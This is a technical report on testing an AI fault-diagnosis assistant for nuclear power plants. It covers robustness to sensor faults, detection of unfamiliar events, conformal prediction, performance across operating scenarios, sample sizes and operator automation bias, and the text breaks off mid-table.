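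Finding a stuck sensor is harder in an emergency than in normal operation, because most signals are changing quickly and a few really are steady. *Unsupervised learning algorithm for signal validation in emergency situations* (Choi, Yoon and Kim, 2022) proposes a detector for stuck sensors in emergencies. It learns how healthy signals behave, so it can also flag kinds of sticking that were not in its training data.

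*An Unsupervised Learning-based Framework for Effective Representation Extraction of Reactor Accidents* (2022) compared two ways of finding the location and size of a pipe break from noisy data with a tenth of the readings missing. Models that went straight from raw readings to a diagnosis gave badly distorted results. Models that first extracted the main features of the data did better, even when a simple classifier made the final diagnosis. According to *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022), most researchers add noise only when testing a finished model, and hardly any design for it from the start.

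Another remedy is to train spare models that can work without a particular sensor. In *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) retrained their fault detector with individual measurements left out, using real data from the cooling-water system of a US plant. An owner could keep such versions in reserve and, when a sensor fails, switch to the one trained without it, but would have to verify every version.

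Random fault injection can make a system look sturdier than it is, because real sensors do not fail at random moments. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes this problem in fusion experiments, where heat and electromagnetic bursts damage sensors just before a sudden loss of the plasma. Yet almost every published evaluation in that field assumes complete, clean data. In a fission plant, steam from a broken pipe can soak nearby instruments. Testers should therefore simulate a steam line break with failures of the sensors near that line, as well as with random failures.

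### Combined faults, new severities and the crew's own actions

One event can hide another when their symptoms are similar. A steam line break cools the reactor circuit, the water in it shrinks, and the level in the pressuriser falls much as it does in a small leak. If the plant has both faults, the network may identify only the steam line break, with a score above 0.80. Testers should check for this case specifically. Developers can also train a model to recognise combinations of faults, as *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* (2024) proposes for pumps, valves and pipes, but they need data for each combination.

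To test the effect of severity, testers simulate events just beyond the range used in training, then more severe ones. Labelling a three-tube rupture as a tube rupture is harmless, even if the network's owner claims only that it works for up to two tubes. The harmful outcome is a confident change of label, for instance from a rupture to a small leak. Testers also need to simulate environmental conditions outside the training range. Agarwal and colleagues found that one motor's temperature rose every summer and fell every winter, so a model trained only on winter data might classify the effects of warm weather as a fault. For this reason, Kim and Zhang (2025) consider environmental conditions and malfunction severity together in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*.

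Operators' actions can change the readings that the network uses to diagnose a fault. If an operator starts a second make-up pump during a small leak, the water level may stop falling, which removes one sign of the leak. Testers can repeat the same leak with the pump started at 20, 60 and 100 seconds, and then with a wrong action, such as throttling a pump that should run. The diagnosis should be the same whether or not the crew responds correctly.

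Deliberately altered data differ from accidental faults because an attacker can choose false readings that agree with each other. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) addresses false data in several reactor signals at once. Owners should not rely on the diagnostic model to defend against such attacks. Protecting the data link comes first, and the crew needs some instruments that do not use that link.

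### How software can recognise unfamiliar input

The 0.80 threshold cannot catch every new kind of event, so developers add a separate check on the input, usually with one of three methods.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If the pressure and water level in the pressuriser always fall together in the training runs, the autoencoder can store the average of the two scaled readings and return it for both. Readings of 0.40 and 0.42 both come back as 0.41, and the squared errors total 0.0002. If the pressure is 0.40 but the level is 0.80, both come back as 0.60. The squared errors then total 0.08, which is 400 times as much, and the software flags the input as unfamiliar. This kind of pattern occurred at Three Mile Island, where the pressure fell while the level rose.

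The same autoencoder can miss readings outside its training range. It reconstructs readings of 0.90 and 0.90 without error, even if neither signal went above 0.60 in training.

Measuring how far a new event lies from the training data can show whether it is unfamiliar. If the event has two readings of 0.90 and the nearest training run has two readings of 0.60, the distance between them is the square root of 0.3² + 0.3², or about 0.42. If familiar runs usually lie within 0.05 of a neighbour, the event is clearly unfamiliar. With 4,800 readings, though, harmless noise in thousands of them adds up and hides the differences that matter. Developers therefore use a neural network to reduce each run to a short list of numbers before measuring distances, but the network may discard the detail that makes a new event different.

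The third method gives the same input to ten networks trained from different starting weights. Disagreement between them can reveal gaps in the training data. They should agree on a familiar rupture, but on an unfamiliar event, five might assign a probability of 0.95 to a small leak while the other five assign 0.95 to a tube rupture. Each network alone would name an event, but the average is below 0.50 for both, so the assistant abstains. Disagreement is useful evidence that the input is unfamiliar, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is familiar, because all ten networks learned from the same simulator and can share its mistakes.

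### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

All three methods produce a score and leave open how high it must be before the assistant abstains. Conformal prediction sets that limit from data. Suppose the developers keep back 199 familiar runs, which they did not use for training, and calculate an unfamiliarity score for each. They want to reject at most 5 per cent of familiar runs. In general, with *m* runs and a permitted rate α, the limit is the *k*-th smallest score, where

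*k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here *k* is 200 × 0.95, or 190, so the limit is the 190th smallest score. The reasoning does not depend on how the network works. If a new familiar run is no different in kind from the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 200. It exceeds the limit only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a chance of 10 in 200, or 5 per cent.

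The guarantee covers only how often familiar runs are rejected. A useless score, such as a random number, would satisfy the guarantee while rejecting 5 per cent of familiar runs and 5 per cent of unfamiliar events.

Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels instead of a single diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient who has either disease B or disease D, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. A higher confidence level makes the set larger. If the calibration runs showed that the assistant should keep every event with a probability of at least 0.15, the set for the earlier case, with 0.71 for a small leak and 0.22 for a tube rupture, would contain both events. That would be more useful than an abstention, because the crew would know to check the radiation monitors next. Coverage means that the set contains the true event at the stated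 rate, but no set can contain a ninth kind of event, because the network has no label for it.

The argument depends on the new run being interchangeable with the calibration runs, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Off-nominal conditions violate this assumption. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), which presents a nuclear diagnosis system called SCOPE, notes that this can happen in a plant when sensors drift, technicians recalibrate them, equipment ages or operators intervene. The paper recommends recalibrating the limit regularly on recent runs that represent the plant. An owner can do that for ordinary trips, but no plant has recent tube-rupture runs to calibrate with.

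Even under ideal conditions, the 5 per cent limit is an average, so the example assistant could meet it while rejecting 2 per cent of uncomplicated trips and 30 per cent of tube ruptures, if ruptures were rare enough among the calibration runs. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, includes the same caveat and adds that accuracy may be lower where new data differ from the calibration data.

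### What nuclear experiments have found

*Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Athe, Cittadino and colleagues, 2025) describes NAMAC, a research system that recommends actions to operators. Its "discrepancy checker" warns the operator when conditions leave the range of the models' training data. Early versions, from 2021, used only a limited set of rules about the models' constraints and bounds. Such rules can detect a pressure outside its range, but they may miss an unusual combination of readings that are each in range. The team has since worked on a language model that explains NAMAC's recommendations, which helps with a different problem.

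Also in 2021, Kim, Arigi and Kim, in *Development of a diagnostic algorithm for abnormal situations using long short-term memory*, combined a classifier with autoencoders that could report an unknown event. Kim's thesis, *Development of Diagnostic and Prognostic Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant* (2022), describes the method. Kim simulated 20 abnormal events on a compact simulator of a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor, recorded 139 signals, added 5 per cent noise and trained the networks on 15 of the events. For each signal, the autoencoder estimated an expected value and spread, so that the same error counted for more on a steady signal than on a variable one. The software reported an unknown event if the resulting score exceeded the training average by more than three standard deviations. Otherwise the classifier named an event, and a second autoencoder, trained only on that event, checked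 the answer. If the check failed, the software tried the next most likely event.

The first check correctly sorted 96.72 per cent of the test samples into known and unknown. About 84 per cent of the samples came from known events, so software that never rejected a sample would have scored about 84 per cent. The check made errors on about 1,880 of the 57,309 samples. If all of these were among the 9,322 unknown samples, it missed about a fifth of them. Of the 49 unknown runs, 36 were steam generator tube leaks, so the score depends mostly on one kind of event. According to the thesis, 115 of the 149 test runs were also used to set the thresholds, so the test was not fully independent.

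In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) left one type of accident out of the training data at a time. Their data came from a compact simulator of the same kind of reactor and covered 19 signals and three types of accident: a coolant leak, a tube rupture and a steam line break. Their method, OpenMax, calculates the network's average raw scores for each known accident and measures how far a new set of scores lies from them. If the distance is unusually large, OpenMax moves part of the score to an extra label, "untrained". For example, if the raw score for a known accident is 8 and the probability that the distance is too large is 90 per cent, 7.2 moves to the new label and 0.8 stays with the known accident.

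For each accident left out of training, the team built three networks with different activation functions (the formula each node applies to its input), making nine in all. All nine classified the known accidents with perfect accuracy, and seven also recognised more than 99 per cent of the data from the accident left out. But when that accident was the steam line break, the result was 99.06 per cent with one activation function, 89.38 with another and 37.77 with the third. Perfect accuracy on known accidents therefore did not show that a network would also recognise an unknown one.

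The 99.06 per cent figure should also be treated with caution. The steam line break data consisted of 1,116 overlapping windows from what works out at 36 simulated runs, so they contain far less independent evidence than 1,116 separate runs would. The researchers also reported results for the setting with the best average accuracy. They acknowledge that an owner could rarely find this setting, because data for unexpected events are generally unavailable. They suggest leaving out known accidents as a substitute.

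*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reported no known use of conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in nuclear engineering. A year later, SCOPE applied it to a public set of simulated accidents, treating coolant leaks, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks as known types. A network reduced each window of measurements to a short list of numbers, and the window's score was its distance to the fifth-nearest training window. Each run was assigned its highest window score, so the 5 per cent limit applied to complete accidents rather than to overlapping windows.

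The system wrongly rejected 3.8 per cent of the known accidents, against a target of 5 per cent. It recognised about 100 per cent of the accidents of four unknown types, including unwanted control rod movements and a break in the line that drains water from the reactor circuit. The paper is inconsistent about the drain line break, which its conclusion still lists among the difficult cases.

For the fifth type, dilution of the boron in the coolant, the system rejected only 8.8 per cent of runs on average and labelled the rest as accidents that were not happening. The average comes from five training attempts and has a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. These figures are consistent with four attempts rejecting none of the dilution runs and the fifth rejecting 44 per cent. Dilution changes the plant so slowly that each window of data looks close to something the system has seen before.

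The author then left out each of the four known accidents in turn. The system recognised three of them almost every time, but only 36 per cent of steam line breaks, which share features with the other accidents. Slow events and events that resemble a known accident are therefore the cases to test first, and are also the most likely to mislead a crew.

SCOPE also shows how many runs a strict limit needs. With 142 calibration runs, the lowest false-rejection rate that conformal prediction can support is 1 in 143. The author set a target of 1 in 100, but an added safety margin pushed the required rate below 1 in 143. The formula then gave an infinite limit, so the system nominally met its strictest false-alarm target but accepted every unknown event.

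Among the scoring methods, distance to the nearest training data did best. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of known and unknown runs, distance scored 0.884, an autoencoder scored 0.803, and a method that compares repeated, randomly altered passes through one network scored no better than about 0.82. The distance score varied by 0.051 between training attempts, so its lead is modest. *GURU* (2026) reports a similar result for a different reactor. A network was trained only on normal data from a simulated microreactor, then tested with disturbances in temperature sensors, heat removal and power. Of the four scoring rules compared, a nearest-neighbour score gave the best balance. Language models that received the data in a prompt were less reliable.

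None of this transfers directly to the example assistant. SCOPE needed about 290 seconds of data for its first decision, well over twice the time the assistant has. Elsewhere, the paper gives 7 to 12 minutes for detection. All the accident studies used simulators for both training and testing.

### Choosing the abstention threshold

Suppose the owner of the example assistant adds a distance check and tests it on 1,000 runs inside the operating envelope and 200 outside it. The assistant rejects 50 of the runs inside the envelope and 180 of those outside. So 5 per cent of familiar events get no diagnosis, and 20 unfamiliar events still get one. All 20 of those diagnoses are wrong, because the assistant has no correct label for these events.

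The owner can change the threshold. The last two columns below show how each setting would perform over 1,000 real trips if 20 of them were unfamiliar. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Rejected inside the envelope (of 1,000) | Rejected outside it (of 200) | Needless abstentions in 1,000 trips | Unfamiliar events diagnosed in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 150 | about 10 | 5 |
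| Chosen | 50 | 180 | 49 | 2 |
| Strict | 150 | 190 | 147 | 1 |
| Very strict | 400 | 196 | 392 | 0.4 |

Moving from the lenient to the chosen setting prevents three wrong diagnoses but adds 39 needless abstentions, or 13 for each wrong diagnosis prevented. Moving from the chosen to the strict setting prevents one more wrong diagnosis but adds 98 needless abstentions. An owner who thinks one wrong diagnosis does as much harm as 50 needless abstentions should stop at the chosen setting.

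An abstention is safe, but it leaves the crew without a second opinion. At the very strict setting, this would happen after about 40 per cent of trips. Even at the chosen setting, 49 of the 67 abstentions would be needless, and operators may learn to dismiss an abstention as a software quirk when it should make them suspicious. The proportion of needless abstentions depends heavily on the assumed 20 unfamiliar trips in 1,000. If there were only 2, about 50 of 52 abstentions would be needless.

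Sampling error is one of two sources of uncertainty in the 90 per cent rejection rate. With 20 misses in 200 independent runs, the true miss rate for the same mixture of events could be anywhere from about 6 to 15 per cent. More runs would narrow that range.

More runs of the same kinds cannot remove the other uncertainty, which is about which event the plant will face. Suppose the 200 runs contain 50 each of four unfamiliar events, and the assistant rejects all 50 of the first three but only 30 of the fourth. If the plant then suffers the fourth event, the chance of a false diagnosis is 40 per cent, not the 10 per cent average across all 200 runs. If it suffers a fifth kind, the test gives no figure. SCOPE's results also depend on which events are tested, with detection at 9 per cent for boron dilution and almost perfect across the other events.

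The owner should report the rejection rate for each kind of event in the test. People who did not build the assistant should choose these kinds, including slow events and events that closely resemble the eight known ones. The developers can also leave out each known event in turn, retrain the network and count how often it rejects the missing event. This tests the method on eight extra networks. Nobody can run the same test on the network used in the control room, because it has trained on all eight events.

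## Checking fairness across operating scenarios

Each of the eight events the assistant was trained on also needs its own score. Suppose the owner tests it on 2,000 new runs inside the operating envelope, and it names the right event in 1,920 of them, or 96 per cent. Only 40 of the runs are small leaks at low power, and it gets 28 of those right, or 70 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent on the other 1,960 runs. If it had missed all 40 leaks, the overall score would still have been 94.6 per cent, so a reader who saw only that score would not have noticed the problem.

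Fairness across scenarios means the absence of unjustified gaps of this kind between events, plant states or units.

### What the word means here

In general frameworks for AI, fairness concerns people. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the absence of bias that unfairly favours or disadvantages a person or group. One of its examples is commercial face recognition that worked poorly for women with black skin. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same meaning. It raises the concern that schemes for adjusting electricity demand could favour richer customers, because poorer ones cannot afford smart meters.

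Nuclear documents use "fairness" in much the same way. The IAEA report lists it among the qualities of human-centred AI, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK regulator, counts it as part of the ethical literacy that operators need. These documents use other terms for plant performance. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss bias and drift in data, and mention non-discrimination only as a matter of ethics. Adelard calls for data that cover the whole range of inputs, including accidents and failed sensors, with a suitable number of examples of each. None of these documents is binding.

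The closest match to the meaning of fairness used here comes from two US national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as systematic error that makes a model's performance inconsistent, and places fairness under the heading of bias and robustness.

An engineer could object that the word "fairness" turns a technical question into a moral one, since a small leak has no interests and can't be wronged by going unrecognised. The word can also bring in measures that make no sense in a plant. Kowald and colleagues list equal acceptance rates as one kind of fairness, which for the example assistant would mean naming all eight events equally often, whatever had happened.

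But the method for checking fairness works in a plant too. The owner divides the results into groups, finds the group with the worst score and asks whether anything justifies the gap. If the assistant works well at unit 1 and badly at unit 2, the people who work at or live near unit 2 carry more of the risk. Because of the objection, it makes sense for the safety case to call the check "performance by scenario", but the breakdown is still needed.

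### Measuring the gaps

Recall is the share of an event's runs in which the assistant correctly identifies it. Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare events, as the IAEA report also notes, but recall exposes them. For example, software that always displayed "uncomplicated trip" would have zero recall for the other seven events.

Worst-scenario performance is the lowest recall in any group, which is 70 per cent in the example. If the assistant recognises every large leak at high power, the gap between best and worst is 30 points. The gap is a poor target because an owner can close it by lowering recall in the best scenario.

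An abstention and a wrong diagnosis lower recall equally, so the owner also needs to weight errors by their consequences. Suppose six of the 12 missed leaks ended in an abstention and six in a wrong diagnosis, and the owner considers a wrong diagnosis 50 times as harmful. If an abstention scores 1 point, the total harm over the 40 runs is 6 + 6 × 50 = 306 points, or about 7.7 per run. If all 12 had been abstentions, the harm would have been 0.3 points per run at the same recall. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the owner should fix them before anyone sees the results.

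#### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the answers that score about 0.9, some 90 per cent should be correct. Suppose the assistant gives 550 such answers and 495 are correct, which is exactly 90 per cent. Of the 550, 500 came from trips at higher power, and 460 of those were correct (92 per cent). The other 50 came from trips at low power, and only 35 were correct (70 per cent). The assistant is therefore badly overconfident at low power, even though its scores match its accuracy overall.

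The groups in this check must be based on something the crew can know without knowing the true event, such as the power level before the trip. Grouping by the true event does not work because, among real small leaks, every answer of "small leak" is correct whatever its score. The comparison would therefore not show whether the scores are reliable.

The mix of training runs also distorts the scores. The assistant trains on roughly as many small leaks as uncomplicated trips. If it scores a leak at 0.80 and an uncomplicated trip at 0.20, and the two are equally common at the plant, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a leak. If uncomplicated trips are 1,000 times as common, the odds become 4 to 1,000, and the probability of a leak is about 0.4 per cent. Adelard finds little evidence that such confidence values correspond to the probability of being right, and advises against relying on them in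 operation. The assistant can still use the 0.80 threshold to decide when to abstain, but the crew should not read a score of 0.80 as an 80 per cent chance.

#### When unequal scores are acceptable

Some gaps between scenarios have a physical cause. A 1-centimetre hole may leak so little water in two minutes that the make-up pumps replace nearly all of it, and the 40 signals look much like those of an ordinary trip. More training cannot recover information that the signals do not contain, so the system should abstain in such cases.

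A small leak should be easier to see after a trip from low power than after one from full power, so low power does not excuse the 70 per cent result. When a typical pressurised water reactor trips from full power, the coolant cools and shrinks, and the falling water level can mask a small leak. After a trip from low power, the coolant shrinks much less. The more likely cause is the training data, which contain 700 small leaks at higher power and only 40 at low power.

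Different consequences can also justify different targets. Adelard notes that acceptable performance may depend on the operating environment and the type of error. For example, software that looks for structural defects might have to perform better on large ones. An owner of the example assistant could require 99 per cent recall for tube ruptures, where delay can release radioactivity, and accept 90 per cent for a failed coolant pump, which the control panel shows directly. Setting a minimum score for each scenario allows for such differences, unlike limiting the gap between scenarios' scores.

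### How many runs each scenario needs

Forty runs do not pin the recall down to 70 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. For a proportion *p* from *n* runs, its two ends at 95 per cent confidence are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

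For 28 correct out of 40, the numerator is 0.748 ± 0.150 and the denominator is 1.096, so the interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent. Seven correct out of ten would give 40 to 89 per cent, and 280 out of 400 would give 65 to 74. For the other 1,960 runs, the interval is about 95.6 to 97.3 per cent. So the weakness at low power is real, but its size is uncertain.

A milder dip in recall could be due to chance. The operating envelope contains 23 combinations of event and power level. If each had 40 runs and a true recall of 96.5 per cent, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one scored 90 per cent or lower, but less than a 1 in a million chance that any had 12 or more misses.

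The owner first decides what the test in each scenario must show, then sets the minimum number of runs. Suppose the requirement is a recall of at least 90 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence. The shortest test that can show this has 29 runs and allows no errors, but a good system would usually fail it. The table shows how an assistant with a true recall of 96.5 per cent in every scenario would do in longer tests that allow some errors.

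| Runs per scenario | Errors allowed | Total runs for 23 scenarios | Chance of passing one scenario | Chance of passing all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 667 | 36% | Almost none |
| 103 | 5 | 2,369 | 85% | 2% |
| 300 | 20 | 6,900 | 99.8% | 95% |

Testing with 103 runs per scenario would take only slightly more than the original 2,000 runs in total, and would give small leaks at low power more than twice as many runs as before. But an assistant that is good in every scenario would still fail in at least one 98 per cent of the time, and its owner would be tempted to explain the failure away. With 300 runs per scenario, a failure is much more likely to reflect a real weakness. As in the earlier tests, the runs have to be independent.

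Dividing each combination into five severities would raise the total to 34,500 runs. The owner should decide before the test how finely to divide the scenarios, because anyone who has seen the results could hide a scenario with poor results by merging it with one that had good results.

### What published results show

Testing a model only on broad fault categories can hide poor accuracy on detailed ones. *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power first-second circuit* (2024) compared three models that sort faults at three levels of detail. For the primary circuit, the accuracy of one of the two older models fell from 95.35 per cent in the broadest categories to 80.41 per cent in the most detailed ones, so its error rate roughly quadrupled. The paper's own model fell only from 97.22 to 96.23 per cent. These scores come from a validation set, not a final test. A single confident answer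 is also no evidence of calibration, though the paper treats a confidence above 96 per cent on one simulated pipe break as a sign of good diagnosis.

Severity matters as much as the type of event. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020), an early study of the NAMAC adviser, tested it on failures in which a coolant pump slowed at different rates. NAMAC had to predict whether the reactor would stay safe after a control action. When the pump slowed gradually, most predictions were right, and a small share were false alarms. In the most severe group, which included accidents outside the training data, NAMAC wrongly predicted a safe outcome in at least 40 per cent of cases.

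Other studies have uneven data, which limits what a breakdown of their results could show. *A Composite Fault Diagnosis Model for NPPs Based on Bayesian-EfficientNet Module* simulated six single faults at 50, 75 and 100 per cent power, but its three combined faults only at 100 per cent. If a model scored worse at full power, the reason might be the combined faults rather than the power level.

The leaks in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* range from 0.1 to 35.1 centimetres in diameter. If the sizes were evenly spaced, fewer than 3 per cent of the runs would have a leak smaller than 1 centimetre, and a model could miss all of these with little effect on its average score.

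Large sample counts can also be misleading. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* has 17,200 samples each for coolant leaks and steam line breaks. The simulator recorded one sample per second, so each set covers 20 runs of 860 seconds. The study used a fifth of its data for testing. If that fifth consisted of whole runs, it would contain four runs of each fault, and four correct diagnoses are compatible with an error rate as high as 53 per cent.

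### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can change the training data, the training method or the way they use the model's output. Kowald and colleagues caution that all three approaches can reduce a model's accuracy.

When data are missing, the natural remedy is to simulate more runs. For a system that monitors leaks, Adelard suggests that the training data might deliberately over-represent different kinds of leak. The owner has to pay for the simulations and check that the simulator is valid at low power. The extra runs may also lead to more false alarms. Suppose they raise recall for small leaks at low power from 70 to 95 per cent, but the assistant now mistakes one more ordinary trip in every 100 for a leak. If 1 real trip in 1,000 is a small leak at low power, then over 1,000 trips the assistant will make, on average, 0.25 more correct diagnoses and raise about ten more false alarms.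 The change is worthwhile only if a missed leak does at least 40 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Reweighting takes less work because it needs no new runs. The developers multiply the training penalty for each of the 40 low-power leaks by 17.5, so that together they count as much as the 700 at higher power. Reweighting adds no information, however, and the network may simply memorise the 40 runs.

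Worst-group training adjusts the weights automatically. After each round, the software calculates the average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for each group. In a common version, it multiplies each group's weight by *e* to the power of that loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. With two groups at equal weight and losses of 0.1 and 1.2, the new weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The next round concentrates on the second group, and its weight keeps rising until the first group has a higher loss.

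This method can go wrong in two ways. A large network may fit every training run perfectly, which leaves no weak group to correct even if the network still fails on new runs. And if ten of the 40 leaks have the wrong label, the group's loss stays high, so the software keeps giving more weight to the mislabeled leaks. Developers should therefore check the labels in small groups by hand and judge the result on runs that the network has not seen.

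A stricter threshold for trips from low power, such as 0.95 instead of 0.80, changes only how the output is used, and it makes the system abstain needlessly more often.

The owner can also remove the weak scenario from the operating envelope. If validation shows that a system is not robust in part of its range, the IAEA report allows restrictions that stop it from operating there or require the operators to take over. But the assistant cannot exclude only small leaks at low power, because it would have to recognise the leak first. It can measure the power before the trip, so in practice the owner has to switch it off for every trip below 15 per cent power and lose its correct answers on all the other events. Adelard doubts that an AI system with only marginal benefits on some inputs can be justified, especially if it introduces significant new hazards. An owner who keeps shrinking the envelope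 may therefore no longer be able to justify installing the assistant.

For the example assistant, new simulations are the best remedy because, judging from the physics, the leak is probably visible at low power. Until a retrained version passes in all 23 scenarios, the owner should switch the assistant off below 15 per cent power and tell the crew why. The third level of Steinmetz and colleagues' four-level maturity scale already requires developers to tell users how large the known biases are and in which conditions not to use the system.

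### Whether the display serves every operator

Fairness in its ordinary sense applies to the people who use the display. An experienced shift technical advisor may know at once why the assistant has abstained, while a new one may think it has malfunctioned. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) asked staff with different jobs and levels of expertise to interpret AI results, and used their answers to adapt the display and its figures.

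Language can cause similar differences. Adelard counts linguistic skill among the abilities people need to work with AI, and recommends that the system and the operator use the same terms. The simplest way is to display event names exactly as they appear in the plant's procedures. When a supplier exports a system, as Rosatom is doing with SIPO at Rooppur in Bangladesh, the translation needs its own check.

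About 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women of northern European descent have difficulty telling some reds and greens apart. Medical checks keep people with severe difficulties out of many control rooms, but a new screen may use shades that those checks do not cover. A display that pairs every colour with a word or a shape avoids the problem.

A plant may have only two or three operators with the same difficulty, too few for a meaningful score. The owner can instead ask each of them to read all nine possible results from the screen, at the usual distance and in the control room's lighting.

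## How operators rely on advice, and how to measure it

An operator who reads the screen correctly still has to decide whether to believe the advice on it. A crew may follow wrong advice, such as treating a tube rupture as a small coolant leak because the assistant diagnosed it as one. It may also reject a correct diagnosis because the last three were wrong. Measures against one error often make the other more likely, and a crew that avoids wrong advice by ignoring the assistant also loses its help.

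A missing warning can mislead people too. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect guidance despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. If the assistant displays "uncomplicated trip" and the crew stops looking for a slow leak, that is an error of omission. Stein writes mainly about engineers who review safety documents, but his evidence comes from aviation, medicine and defence.

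### Why experienced people follow wrong advice

Reading an answer takes less effort than working one out, so people tend to use automated advice in place of their own search for evidence, which is the core of automation bias. Once a system names a likely cause, people also look less widely for others. A crew that has read "small coolant leak" will look for signs of a leak and may be slow to check the radiation monitors on the steam lines.

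The effect is large enough to measure in trained professionals. Stein cites an experiment in which hospital residents read heart traces using a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent. Across several studies of clinical decision aids, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after seeing the advice.

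People check an assistant's advice less after it has been reliable for a long time, which researchers call complacency. Suppose a crew uses the example assistant in 20 simulated trips, and it is right 96 per cent of the time. The chance that the crew never sees a wrong answer is 0.96 to the power 20, or 44 per cent. A crew that never sees one learns that checking is a waste of time. A very unreliable assistant would not have this effect, because the crew would soon stop using it.

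Time pressure adds to the problem. The crew in the earlier example has eight minutes to compare the assistant's answer with its own findings, but it spends those minutes confirming that pumps have started, reading procedures aloud and answering the telephone. Checking the advice is the easiest task to drop.

Loss of skill develops more slowly. An operator needs a better diagnosis to reject a wrong one, and people who seldom diagnose events themselves get worse at it. Bye asks whether operators who have spent a long time only monitoring a plant can still step in, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will be able to review the machine's work.

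Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. A crew of four is not necessarily a better check than one operator. In one line of experiments that Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both commission and omission, but requiring them to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. Training also helps, particularly if trainees experience deliberate failures of the automation instead of just hearing that it can fail.

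There is less research on when people reject good advice. Frequent false alarms are an obvious cause. Perceived risk also matters. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for INL and found that higher risk made people rely on automation more in some settings and less in others. They found no research on how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

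Much of the basic research on automation used students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in a leading analysis of automation's effects included anyone other than students. Professionals do not always behave as student experiments predict. For example, when licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scope simulator, they became more aware of the plant's state as the degree of automation rose, although the analysis had suggested they would become less aware. The NRC has tried to close this gap in its own research on human performance by following three baseline experiments with a fourth, which used formerly licensed operators to test how far the findings generalised.

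### Why asking about trust is not enough

The easiest way to study reliance is to ask people whether they trust the system. INL did this with an interface that diagnoses faults in a plant's cooling-water pumps and shows which measurements influenced the diagnosis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 32 people who saw the interface at a nuclear conference. Of these, 27 agreed that it gave them enough information to trust its recommendation, and 28 agreed that the explanation made them more comfortable with it. Only seven said they would trust the model over their own conclusion, while nine said they would not and 16 were neutral.

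These answers describe attitudes towards a demonstration. Nobody had to act on a recommendation, and most respondents were not the maintenance staff INL had designed the tool for. The answers would have been just as favourable if the explanations had been persuasive but wrong.

People are poor judges of what they will do. Pilots in the cockpit research that Stein describes had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did so in the simulator. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) similarly warns about judging explanations by users' opinions of them.

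Trust is still worth recording because it helps to explain behaviour. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, includes experiments with a simulated decision aid that made either half or twice as many errors as the participants. Trust predicted reliance, but both depended on whether people had a good explanation for the aid's errors. After measuring how often crews ignore the assistant, an owner could therefore use a questionnaire to find out why.

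### Planting wrong advice

To measure reliance directly, testers deliberately give crews some wrong recommendations. They don't need the real model, because in a simulator they can choose the event and script what the screen displays. For example, they run a tube rupture, show "small coolant leak", and record which instruments the crew reads, how long it takes, its final diagnosis and its first action. Other crews handle the same rupture with a correct display, and others with no assistant.

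If the crew makes its own diagnosis before it sees the assistant's, as in the concept of operations described earlier, testers can count how often the crew changes its mind. Suppose that in 40 runs the crew is right at first and the assistant is wrong, and the crew switches to the wrong answer in ten of them. In another 20 runs, the crew is wrong at first and the assistant is right, and the crew keeps its wrong answer in eight. The crew has followed wrong advice in 25 per cent of the first group and rejected right advice in 40 per cent of the second. Testers learn little about reliance from runs in which the crew and the assistant agree from the start.

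Both rates are necessary to judge a change in the display. The invented figures below compare three versions of a screen.

| | Plain diagnosis | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
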